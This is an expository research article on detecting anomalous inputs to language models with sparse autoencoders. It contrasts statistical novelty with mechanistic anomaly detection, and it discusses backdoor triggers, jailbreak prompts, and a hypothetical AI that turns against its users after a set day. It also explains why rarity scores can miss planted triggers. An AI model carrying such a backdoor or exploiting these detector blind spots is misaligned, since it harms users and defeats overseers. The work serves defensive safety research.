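# Statistical novelty and different mechanisms in anomaly detection with sparse dictionaries

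## Sparse dictionaries, trusted data and the detection task

Anomaly detection is the search for cases that do not fit a reference set of normal ones. Banks use it on card payments, and factories use it on sensor readings. Anyone who has a neural network can search its intermediate values for anomalies, as well as its inputs and outputs. Some detectors read these values through a sparse dictionary, or sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is a second, smaller network that rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. These detectors flag an input if it activates dictionary units that were inactive on the reference data, but it is hard to know what such a flag means.

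Suppose a company uses a language model to answer its customers and has checked the model on several thousand English questions. It then receives a harmless question in Finnish about when a parcel will arrive, and the model answers it properly. Another message, about a parcel and in English, contains a short phrase that somebody planted during the model's training, which makes the model approve a refund against company policy.

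A detector should flag the second message, but one that counts unfamiliar units will very probably flag the first, because its Finnish words fire units that English customer questions leave silent. It will flag the second only if the phrase, or whatever the phrase sets off, fires an unfamiliar unit, and a phrase made of everyday English words may not. The company may well want to know about the Finnish message, since nobody checked the model in Finnish. But that is a gap in testing, which calls for a different response from a planted phrase.

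The Finnish message is statistically novel because the internal values it produces are improbable relative to the reference set. The English message involves a different mechanism, which means, roughly, that the output depends on a part of the computation that did not matter on the reference set. Paul Christiano made this distinction in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 research plan from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Ordinary anomaly detection flags inputs that are themselves outliers, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) flags inputs that the model handles in an unusual way.

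### From activations to latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of blocks. These numbers are called activations. Inside each block, an attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron processes each token separately. Each adds its result to the vector it received, and the running total is called the residual stream. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) examines models including Llama 3.1 8B, in which each token's vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 blocks.

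A single entry of an activation vector seldom means anything on its own. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. If so, each activation vector is a weighted sum of a few of these directions, and it should be possible to recover them, which is what an SAE is meant to do.

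The first half of the SAE, the encoder, takes an activation vector x, multiplies it by a matrix, adds a constant vector and sets every negative result to zero:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Each entry of z belongs to one latent, that is, one unit of the dictionary. Its value is never negative, and on most inputs it is exactly zero. The second half, the decoder, turns these values back into an activation vector:

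x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is the direction of one latent. If only two latents are active, with activations 4.0 and 1.5, then x̂ is 4.0 times the first latent's direction plus 1.5 times the second's, plus the constant c. The reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared distance between x and x̂.

Training adjusts W, b, D and c on many millions of activation vectors so as to make the following loss small:

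L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term rewards a faithful copy. The second charges for every bit of latent activation, and λ sets the price. With the first term alone, the SAE could copy x by switching on thousands of latents at once, and with the second alone it would do best to stay silent. (Designers also have to fix the length of the columns of D, or account for it in the penalty. Otherwise the SAE can escape the charge by shrinking z and stretching D.)

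*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes several other ways to enforce sparsity, including TopK, which keeps only the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Suresh and colleagues assume that an unexpected input will either need more latents than usual or leave a larger reconstruction error. TopK caps the number of active latents, which hides the first effect, so Suresh and colleagues use only dictionaries trained with the penalty above.

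Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A detector that reads only the latents would miss the remaining variance, which could be up to 35%.

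### Reading a latent as a concept

Researchers usually name a latent after the texts that activate it. In the best-known case, Templeton and colleagues found a latent whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also fired on pictures of the bridge and descriptions of it in several other languages. When they set the latent to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The label was therefore supported by both the inputs that made the latent fire strongly and the latent's effect on what the model wrote.

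They had more trouble measuring how reliably a latent fires whenever its supposed concept is present. This is a problem for a detector because, without a good measure of that reliability, an inactive latent is weak evidence that the concept is missing.

The label remains an interpretation. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the match between units and concepts as a natural hypothesis, but grants that some units do not clearly correspond to any concept. Leask and colleagues go further and distinguish latents, which the SAE learns, from features of the data. In one of their examples, the data consist of coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can cover them with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger dictionary may use nine, one for each combination, so that each input activates one latent instead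 of two. Suppose the reference set contains blue circles and red squares but no blue squares. Given the same network and the same blue square as input, the small dictionary activates two familiar latents, while the large one activates a latent that was never active on the reference set.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) also casts doubt on the labels. The researchers trained SAEs in which either the directions or the firing patterns were kept at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on a standard automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The result is more direct evidence against the test than against the dictionaries, but it means that a plausible label proves little.

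Korznikov and colleagues' second experiment is more worrying for anyone looking for rare events. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some very rare, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents. Three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance, but they recovered almost exclusively the most frequent directions. Templeton and colleagues saw something similar in a real model, where chemical elements mentioned often in the training text nearly always had their own latent and seldom-mentioned ones did not. They estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion working latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. A planted phrase is rare by design, so it may well have no latent of its own, in which case it can show up only as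 a mixture of other latents or in the reconstruction error.

### Trusted data, scores and thresholds

In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner describes a task with a model, a trusted set of inputs on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a set of untrusted inputs, some normal and some perhaps anomalous. The task is hard because the untrusted inputs are unlabelled. With labels, one could train an ordinary classifier to separate the normal inputs from the anomalous ones.

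A detector scores each untrusted input and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. With a sparse dictionary, the score can simply be the number of active latents that never fired on the trusted set. Such latents exist because researchers generally train the dictionary on much broader text than the trusted set. To choose the threshold, the company in the example might hold back some of its English questions, score them, and pick the value that only 1% of them exceed. The false alarm rate would then be about 1% for messages that resemble the trusted ones, but it could be close to 100% for messages in Finnish.

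The data available to the detector before it scores an input also matters. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) distinguishes two settings. In online detection, the detector learns only from trusted data and must score each new input as it arrives, which suits cases where even the first failure would do serious harm. In offline detection, the detector also has a batch of test inputs, which are marked as belonging to the batch but not as normal or anomalous.

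A batch can help because anomalies of the same kind tend to resemble one another. EleutherAI's *mad research update* points out that this benefit depends on there being only a few kinds of anomaly. If every anomaly is of a new kind, the batch contains no repeated pattern to learn.

One of the group's offline methods compares the spread of the test activations with that of the trusted ones and gives extra weight to the direction in which the test batch varies most relative to the trusted data. This could easily backfire on the company's messages. A batch with 300 Finnish questions and ten triggered ones varies mainly between English and Finnish, so the extra weight would probably make the detector more sensitive to the Finnish questions instead of the triggered ones.

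### Backdoors as test cases, and how to read AUROC

To test a detector, researchers need inputs whose mechanism they already know, and backdoors provide such inputs. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in training and set off by an input pattern called the trigger. For example, in Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, however, the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question, and the target answer agrees with the user, right or wrong. After training, the model says that the capital of Peru is Lima, unless the trigger is present and the user has suggested Quito.

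Ordinary testing does not reveal a backdoor, because accuracy on questions without the trigger stays where it was, at about 0.88 for Khilar's models. With the trigger, a working backdoor succeeds on nearly all questions. Finding the trigger by guessing is impractical, since the model splits it into four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, which allows almost six billion billion sequences of that length. The backdoor can also produce correct answers. If the user writes the trigger and suggests Lima when that is the right answer, the model can answer "Lima" simply by agreeing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) starts from the problem that labels can often confirm that an output is right but cannot reliably establish whether normal internal mechanisms produced it.

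*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces backdoors to the BadNets attack on image classifiers and lists triggers that later work used on text, including rare tokens, inserted sentences, changed characters, writing style and syntax. A style or syntax trigger need not contain any unusual words. Some backdoors are deliberately harmless. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) study the Gaperon models, which were trained by their makers to continue an English text in French after the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and in German after another mock-Latin phrase.

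Backdoors appeal to ARC because two clearly different mechanisms drive the model's behaviour, success is easy to check, and even tiny models can be used. Detection is also comparatively easy, since the detector receives the triggered input and only has to recognise it. Searching a model for a backdoor without ever seeing the trigger is a separate problem, which ARC considers much harder. ARC concedes that backdoors are more artificial than the distinctions it ultimately cares about.

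The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen anomalous input higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. EleutherAI tested detectors on models trained to answer truthfully when a prompt named one group of characters and to follow a faulty rule when it named another. Its best online method averaged an AUROC of 0.87 over the datasets, and its best offline method averaged 0.94.

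The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it does not show how far false alarms can outnumber detections when anomalies are rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 contains a trigger, and at the chosen threshold a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it catches 90 triggered ones and raises about 50,000 false alarms.

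A detector's AUROC also depends on which normal inputs the testers include. A detector might always score Finnish questions highest, triggered English questions next and untriggered English questions lowest. Its AUROC would be a perfect 1 if all the normal test inputs were untriggered English questions, but only 0.5 if half of them were in Finnish.

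## What a rarity score measures

A detector has to reduce thousands of latent activations to one number that it can compare with a threshold. Researchers have tried several formulas for this. The four below all measure how improbable an input's activations are, and none includes a term for how the model then produces its answer.

### Four scores

The simplest is the count of unfamiliar latents, which Johnston and colleagues call the L₀ distance:

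N(x) = the number of latents i with zᵢ > 0 on x and zᵢ = 0 on every trusted input

The count ignores how strongly latents fire. A latent that fired even once on the trusted set, however weakly, is treated as familiar, so enlarging the trusted set cannot raise a message's count.

Mahalanobis distance does use strength. It measures how far an input lies from the trusted average, relative to the spread of the trusted data. The full version also takes account of how the variables move together, which for a dictionary of 65,536 latents would require a table of more than four billion entries. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* describes a shortcut that treats the latents as independent:

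M(x) = Σᵢ (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of latent i on the trusted set. The distance is the square root of this sum, but it ranks inputs the same way. The formula is undefined for a latent that never fired on the trusted set, because its variance is zero. We could drop such latents, but the count relies on them. We could instead add a small constant to every variance. With a constant of 0.01, an unfamiliar latent at strength 2 adds 400 to the score, and with 0.0001 it adds 40,000, so the arbitrary choice of constant can determine which inputs score highest.

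Reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², measures how much of the input the active latents fail to reconstruct, regardless of which latents are active. It needs a baseline because dictionaries also reconstruct normal inputs imperfectly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) call this unexplained variance "dark matter" in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

Suresh and colleagues combine the error with the latents in what they call an energy score:

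F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

The number s is the median reconstruction error on the dictionary's training data, and pᵢ is the fraction of that data on which latent i fires. With natural logarithms, a latent that fires 10% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one that fires 0.01% of the time has a weight of 9.2.

The weights come from probability theory. Suppose that each latent is either silent or active at strength 1, and that the latents fire independently. The probability of a firing pattern is then the product of pᵢ for every active latent and 1 − pᵢ for every silent one. Its negative logarithm is

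−log P(z) = C + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

where C is the same for every input. In this simple case, then, the second half of the energy score is the improbability of the firing pattern, apart from a constant. Mahalanobis distance has a similar basis, because it gives the improbability of an input if each latent follows its own bell curve. For latents that are either on or off, an active latent adds (1 − p)/p to the Mahalanobis sum, and the logarithm of the same ratio to the energy score. At a frequency of 0.01% that means 9,999 in one and 9.2 in the other.

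Real latents vary in strength, so a common latent can add more to the energy score than a rare one. A latent with a frequency of 10% adds 22 if it fires at strength 10, while a latent a thousand times rarer adds 18.4 at strength 2. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls latents with a frequency above 10% *dense*. If a latent fires on more than half of all tokens, its weight is negative, so the input appears more normal the more strongly the latent fires.

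These formulas use only the activation vector, the dictionary and the reference data. If an engineer replaced all the blocks above the layer that the detector reads with blocks from another model, the answers would change completely, but all four scores would stay the same. A score may still reflect unusual processing in the blocks below that layer, because they produced the activations, but unusual words can also raise it.

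Including the model's answer in a rarity score doesn't necessarily make the score sensitive to a different mechanism. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compares an image's latents with the average latents of the class that an image classifier predicts. For one classifier, the score's AUROC averaged 0.92 on images from outside the training distribution and reached 0.99 on handwritten digits, which are harmless. The prediction determines which average is used, but the score doesn't measure how the classifier reached that prediction. Karmacharya and colleagues accurately describe the method as a way to detect changes in the data.

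### A harmless snippet and an attack

An invented example shows how far the scores can go wrong. Take three messages to the company's model, all with the same reconstruction error:

- A clean question activates 20 latents at strength 1, each with a frequency of 0.1. The latent term of its energy score is 20 × log 9, or about 43.9.
- A harmless message with a snippet of computer code activates the same 20 latents, plus three with a frequency of 0.0001 at strength 2. These add 3 × 2 × log 9,999, which brings the term to about 99.2.
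- A triggered message activates the same 20 latents, plus two more with a frequency of 0.1 at strength 1. Its term is 22 × log 9, or about 48.3.

The snippet scores more than twice as high as the attack, so any threshold low enough to catch the attack also flags the snippet. It would also flag many clean questions. If the dictionary has 200 latents that each fire independently with a frequency of 0.1, a clean question activates 20 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 4, so two extra latents are well within the normal range.

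The other scores do no better. The table below shows how much each score rises over the clean question. These values hold if the trusted set for the count contains no code, and if the Mahalanobis distance uses the stated frequencies, with each latent always firing at the same strength.

| Score | Code snippet | Triggered message |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar latents | +3 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis sum, independent latents | about +30,000 | about +18 |
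| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Energy score | +55.3 | +4.4 |

The example assumes that the trigger activates only common latents. If it activated a rare one, the detector would flag the trigger, but for the same reason it flags the snippet.

### Three reference sets

The frequencies in the example could come from the model's training data, the dictionary's training data, or the trusted set. The count and the Mahalanobis distance use the trusted set, while the energy score uses the dictionary's training data. One could calculate the energy score's pᵢ on the trusted set instead, but a latent that never fired there would have a frequency of zero and an infinite weight.

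The choice of reference data matters a great deal for the company's two messages. The Finnish question is new relative to the trusted set, but it may be fairly ordinary relative to the model's training data, since Llama-sized models have usually been trained on some Finnish. The planted phrase is also missing from the trusted set, and very probably from the dictionary's data. But it occurred in the model's training data, perhaps thousands of times, so it is not novel relative to that data.

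In one of Suresh and colleagues' experiments, the model and the dictionary were trained on the same 650 million tokens of children's stories, so the two reference sets are the same. In their work on Llama 3.1 8B, the sets differ because the company Goodfire trained the dictionary on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, while Llama was trained on a far broader range of text. A high energy score on Llama therefore means that an input is unusual compared with chatbot conversations, and Llama may have been trained on plenty of similar text.

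All three sets differ in Johnston and colleagues' experiments. They trained their dictionary on the base model, before the fine-tuning that added the faulty rule, and their trusted set contained only easy questions. If fine-tuning created a new direction in the activations, the dictionary could not have learned a latent for it.

Whoever trains a dictionary can also change the frequencies on purpose. An Anthropic post on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes dictionaries trained on extra biology text to learn better biology latents. The extra text should make those latents more frequent in the dictionary's data, and so reduce the energy score of a biology question even though the question and the model are unchanged.

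A more basic objection is that a dictionary learns from examples, so nothing in its training would lead it to develop a latent for an anomaly that was absent from the training data. If the company also has unchecked messages, some of which may contain the trigger, it can reduce this problem by training the dictionary on all its messages and then using the checked ones to identify which latents are normal. The trigger might then get its own latent, but this is unlikely if it appears in only one message in 10,000. Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries recovered few rare directions. Finnish is probably more common than the trigger, so it has a better chance.

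A dictionary trained only on normal data may still be useful if anomalies combine familiar latents in unfamiliar ways. Suppose two latents always fire together on the trusted set, and a new message activates only one of them. The count, the independent Mahalanobis distance and the energy score all miss this unusual pattern because they add up the latents one at a time. A detector could instead use correlations between latents, or whole circuits built from them.

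A missing latent should increase reconstruction error, because the dictionary can't rebuild what that latent would have represented. But it is not clear that this requires a *sparse* dictionary, since an ordinary autoencoder, which squeezes each activation through a small number of units, should also rebuild familiar activations well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large error also shows only that the dictionary lost a lot of information, which the model's later layers may or may not have used.

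### Typos, Shakespeare and jailbreaks

Suresh and colleagues wanted to test their scores on inputs that were certainly new to the model, which is difficult if the model was trained on much of the internet. They therefore trained a small, 25-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. They then gave a chosen share of the words one typo each, by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a character with one from a nearby key or changing the capitalisation. Each character is one token and the typos never change a word's length, so the number of tokens stayed the same.

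Text with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more distinct latents in layer 6 than the same text without typos. The increase was almost linear in the share of misspelled words. The mean energy score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 for stories with typos in half of the words. The energy score detected typos with an AUROC of 0.82 when 20% of the words were misspelled and 0.999 when 80% were. Mahalanobis distance on the activations had AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.98 at the same typo rates.

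At 20% typos, the two scores were almost uncorrelated across the same samples (−0.07), but the correlation rose to 0.66 at 80%. The scores are based on different models of what is normal, and these models can assign low probability to different texts when the change is small.

Suresh and colleagues also tested changes of style. The same small model gave a mean energy score of 600.4 on Shakespeare and 558.0 on more modern poems. Shakespeare scored as more anomalous than stories with a typo in every other word. This makes sense if the score measures unfamiliarity, since the model was trained only on children's stories, but it would be strange if the score measured how suspicious a text is.

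For a more realistic test, they added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects, and left the instructions and worked examples unchanged. Typos in 5% of the words reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. The number of active latents in layer 19 increased as they added more typos. On MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude questions that models may have seen in training, typos in 75% of the words reduced accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3%, and the number of active latents rose by up to 10.2%.

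The jailbreak experiment is closer to the company's problem because a jailbreak is an attack, a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. Suresh and colleagues gave Llama 9,938 of these prompts, and another model classified 4,571 as successful. They selected the 100 latents whose activity on the prompt's last token correlated most strongly with success. Successful prompts activated an average of 10.2 of these latents, compared with 5.3 for unsuccessful prompts.

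This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the latents were selected for their association with success, and successful prompts are bound to activate more of them in the same data. Suresh and colleagues do report that successful prompts also activated more latents overall, which doesn't depend on the selection. But a detector that used only the number of additional latents classified just 68% of the prompts correctly. All of the prompts were also jailbreak attempts. The researchers did not set out to compare attacks with harmless prompts, so a harmless request for a sonnet might well score higher than a successful jailbreak.

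### Are the extra latents spurious?

Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra latents as "spurious concepts" that the model infers when given unfamiliar input, and also call them unnecessary in their plain-language summary. For typos, the main evidence is that the number of active latents rises while accuracy falls.

At least two explanations fit this. The model may process misspelled text the same way as clean text, but make more mistakes because the text contains less usable information. Or typos may change the processing itself, by activating parts of the model that are inactive on clean text or by disabling parts that are needed.

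The benchmark results hint at a different mechanism. Typos in 5% of the words lowered Llama's MMLU score by almost 16 points, while typos in 75% of the words lowered its MMLU-CF score by only about 7. Perhaps Llama had memorised some of the MMLU questions and the typos prevented it from recognising them, which would be a real change of mechanism. This is only a guess, and the two exams differ in other ways. The latent count rose on both exams, so it can't be used to test this explanation.

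The count on Llama has another possible cause. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, by Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), points out that misspelled words often split into more tokens. For example, "young" is one token but "youneg" is two. More tokens give latents more opportunities to fire, regardless of how the model processes those tokens. The small model avoids this problem because it reads single characters, but Suresh and colleagues describe no comparable control for Llama. Tsuji and colleagues controlled for token count in their own experiments by splitting correctly spelled words into as many tokens as the misspelled ones.

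They used it to look for "typo neurons", units in the multilayer perceptrons that respond more strongly to typos than to either kind of clean text. The task was to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". The smallest Gemma 2 model answered 86% of the questions correctly when the definition contained a typo. When the researchers switched off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to typos, accuracy fell to 73%, whereas switching off the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. So at least some of the extra activity helps the model recover the intended word.

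Switching off the same neurons also reduced accuracy on clean text, from 100% to 84%. Typos therefore seem to make the model rely more on mechanisms it already uses, which favours the first explanation. Not all of the activity is helpful, though. In the two larger Gemma models, more of the typo neurons were in the early layers when the model got the answer wrong. These results are about neurons, not latents, so they don't directly show what Suresh and colleagues' extra latents do, but they make it hard to accept that those latents are "unnecessary" without testing them.

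As further evidence, Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama so that its latent activations on successful jailbreaks moved towards the average for unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the share of successful attacks fell from 46% to 7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on MMLU. This is a useful defence, but the training moved Llama towards the average internal state from which it refuses, which should produce refusals whether or not the extra latents had been distracting it.

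They applied the same method to questions about passages containing speech-recognition errors, training Llama to bring its latents closer to those for the clean passages. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. On clean passages, it rose by nearly as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from training on this kind of question rather than from removing spurious latents.

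## What a different mechanism is when the weights are fixed

The typos in Suresh and colleagues' experiments may have changed how Llama processed the text, but it isn't obvious what such a change could be. After training, a network's weights are fixed, and it multiplies every input by the same matrices in the same order. The company's clean question, the Finnish one and the triggered message all pass through the same blocks, so in one sense the model processes every input the same way.

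We could instead say that two inputs share a mechanism if they activate exactly the same units, since a network built from ReLUs, which turn negative numbers into zero, is a linear formula as long as the same units stay active. But in a network with many thousands of units, hardly any two inputs do that. The weights alone therefore give us either one mechanism for everything or nearly as many mechanisms as inputs. For a more useful definition, we have to decide which parts of the computation account for the normal cases.

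### A network with three inputs

A very small network shows what that decision involves:

y = 2a + 10 relu(b + c − 1.5)

Suppose y is a refund in euros, a is the delay in weeks, and b and c show whether a message contains each of two everyday words (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't). On the trusted set, a is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each word appears in 40% of the messages, but no message contains both. The sum b + c therefore never exceeds 1, so the ReLU always outputs zero and y = 2a is exactly right for every trusted message.

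One new message has a delay of five weeks and contains neither word. Its delay is far outside the trusted range, but the network outputs a refund of €10, as y = 2a predicts. A second new message has a delay of half a week and contains both words. Each of these values is within the trusted range on its own, but the network outputs €6, while y = 2a predicts €1. The other €5 comes from a part of the network that had no effect on any trusted message.

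The explanation y = 2a depends on b + c staying below 1.5. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu of ARC described an AI that checks every day whether it has reached day 50 and, if it has, turns against its users. If training covers only the first 40 days, the check always finds that it hasn't, and any explanation of the AI's good behaviour in training has to rely on that. On day 50 the explanation fails, so Xu considers this a different mechanism, even though the AI ran the same check every day. He contrasts this with a model that has learned to add and receives larger numbers than it has seen before. If it uses the same algorithm, the mechanism is the same, as with the five-week delay.

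### Different from which explanation?

These verdicts depend on choosing y = 2a as the explanation. The full formula also explains the trusted set, and it predicts the correct output for every input, so relative to it no input involves a different mechanism. At the other extreme, if someone explained the trusted refunds by saying that they average €1, almost every message would depend on something the explanation leaves out.

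A third candidate is y = min(2a, 2), which caps the refund at €2. It is also exact on the trusted set, where no refund exceeds €2, but it predicts €2 for the five-week delay, which makes the harmless message look anomalous. We can reject it because the network contains no cap. An explanation has to consist of parts of the actual computation, and a curve fitted to inputs and outputs may not. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) similarly warns that fitted predictors may need adapting when the inputs shift, even if the true relation stays the same, because fitting favours simple functions that work where the data were dense.

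Jenner's version of the idea includes this requirement. It treats the network as a graph, with a node for each step of the computation and an arrow wherever one step uses another's result. An explanation is a subgraph that is enough to account for the output on trusted inputs. In the example, the subgraph is the path from a to y. An input is anomalous if the rest of the graph has an important effect on its output. The method requires less than a human-readable account of the network, because nobody needs to know what any node represents.

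But the whole graph also suffices on trusted inputs, so we need a rule for choosing among explanations. Erik Jenner and his collaborators suggest searching for an explanation that works on the trusted data but fails on the new input, and flagging the input if the search finds one. For the message with both words, y = 2a is such an explanation. For the five-week delay, y = 2a and the full formula both give €10, so the search finds nothing.

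ARC proposes a similar rule and adds that it depends crucially on which explanations the search includes. An explanation may select terms from a sum, but not individual inputs. If "y = 2a, except when a is exactly 5" counted as an explanation, it would fit the trusted set perfectly and fail on the five-week delay, and a similar exception could be written for any new input.

### How much of the output?

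Under Christiano's definition, a difference in mechanism is a matter of degree. Let f be the model combined with some property of its output, and let E[f] be the average of f on the trusted set. For a new input x*, ARC asks how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation in f on the trusted set.

The average refund in the example is €1. The refund for the five-week delay is €9 above the average, and the delay accounts for the whole difference. The refund for the message with both words is €5 above the average. None of that comes from the delay, because the message's delay of half a week is exactly average. If the delay were a full week and both words appeared, the refund would be €7, and the delay would account for €1 of the €6 difference, or one sixth.

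The answer also depends on which property of the output f measures. Suppose a clerk reviews every refund above €4, and a message has both a five-week delay and both words. The network's refund is €15 and the explanation predicts €10, so the amount depends on the ReLU, but the clerk reviews the refund either way. Khilar's backdoored model raises the same problem when it names the right capital only because the user suggested it. Comparing predicted and actual answers can't reveal this, so we would have to check the steps in between.

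Real trusted sets are messier than this one, so we can't expect an explanation to cover everything. Xu's example in Filan's interview is a vault with a camera and a scale that each detect whether a diamond is present. The diamond is there half the time, and each sensor is on half the time. Both are on together half the time, rather than the quarter we would expect if they were independent, because the diamond sets off both. Any good explanation therefore has to include the diamond. Noise can also set off either sensor, and very occasionally it sets off both at once. An explanation that covers 99.9% of the variance can leave out that coincidence. If somebody then steals the diamond and manipulates both sensors, the result depends on the part that the explanation left out.

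A threshold such as 99.9% is ambiguous because it can apply to messages or to variance. Suppose the two words do appear together in one trusted message out of 1,000. The formula y = 2a is still right for 99.9% of the messages, but it explains only about 93% of the variance in refunds, because the coincidence adds €5 while the delay adds at most €2. If we require 99.9% of the messages, the explanation leaves out the ReLU and the message with both words is anomalous, but if we require 99.9% of the variance, the explanation must include the ReLU and the same message is normal. We could leave the ReLU out under the variance requirement only if the words appeared together in fewer than about one message in 75,000.

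### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) experimentally tests the claim that a part of the network is irrelevant. The researcher expresses an explanation as a graph of the network, a simpler graph of what it supposedly computes, and a map from the simpler graph to the network's graph. The algorithm then runs the network with activations swapped between inputs. Parts that are irrelevant under the explanation get their values from random other inputs, while relevant parts get theirs from inputs that share whatever property is supposed to matter. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

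To test y = 2a, we keep each message's delay and take b and c from another trusted message. The ReLU still outputs zero and the refund doesn't change, so the explanation passes. Causal scrubbing uses such swaps to score an explanation over a whole dataset, but we can also apply them to a single new message. The message with the five-week delay still gets €10 after the swap. The message with both words drops from €6 to €1, so its refund depended on the words, which y = 2a leaves out.

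Both words have to come from the same donor message. If b came from one trusted message and c from another, both would be 1 in 16% of the swaps, and each of those swaps would add €5. Redwood Research uses one donor for all the irrelevant inputs to a step, because otherwise the result would depend on how the researcher had drawn the graph. Using a single donor limits the test to combinations that occurred. It also misses a chance to discover the ReLU before anyone exploits it, since mixing donors would have created the dangerous combination by accident.

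Redwood Research wants to know whether the information in a part matters, so it takes the values of irrelevant parts from another input rather than setting them to zero. This removes the information while keeping the values realistic. Suppose a unit always outputs 3, and a later step subtracts 3. The unit carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero would change every refund.

The published explanations of real networks are incomplete, even when the networks are small. For a network that checked whether brackets were balanced, an explanation that combined two claims about its attention heads recovered 88% of its performance, and adding a third, more specific claim reduced this to 72%. For induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, the researchers' first explanation recovered 35% of the performance, and several revisions raised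 this to 86%. In both cases, normal behaviour already depended on parts that the explanation left out or described wrongly. A detector built on such an explanation therefore can't flag every input that uses an unexplained part, and has to measure whether those parts matter more than they usually do.

Passing the test doesn't prove an explanation right, either, because causal scrubbing can't separate two properties that always coincide in the data. Suppose each message also includes the number of weeks the customer claims to have waited, d, and d always equals a on the trusted set. The explanation y = 2d would pass, although the network doesn't use d. If a later customer exaggerates, the refund will no longer match 2d and the message will look anomalous, even though the network computed the refund the same way as before.

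Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later concluded that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy, and regretted having tried. If he is right, definitions that start from an explanation may be sound, but there are few faithful explanations to apply them to.

### Unchanged and replaced equations

Statisticians draw a similar distinction for whole datasets. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between inputs and output stays the same. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives the example of a service whose users become more or less active. The mechanism is unchanged if there are more young users but each age group behaves as before. It has changed if activity changes while its direct causes stay the same.

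Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, apply the distinction to single observations. They describe each variable Xⱼ by a structural equation, which gives its value as a function fⱼ of its direct causes Paⱼ and some random noise Uⱼ. A mechanistic anomaly replaces the equation's result:

Xⱼ = (1 − Zⱼ) fⱼ(Paⱼ, Uⱼ) + Zⱼ Oⱼ

The switch Zⱼ is almost always 0. When it is 1, Xⱼ takes the value Oⱼ, which is unrelated to the usual causes. An extreme value of the causes or the noise leaves the switch at 0, so it is only an unusual input to an unchanged equation. Suhr and colleagues point out that even the best possible classifier may mistake a very unlikely result of the normal equations for a mechanistic anomaly.

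They tested their method on 5,000 New York taxi trips, and two of the three trips it most confidently flagged as mechanistic anomalies had a fare of exactly $52. One of them covered 1.8 miles in about eight and a half minutes. Both passengers paid the flat rate for Kennedy Airport, so the normal fare equation did not apply. A very long trip with a high fare would have been an unusual input to that equation, but the equation would still have applied.

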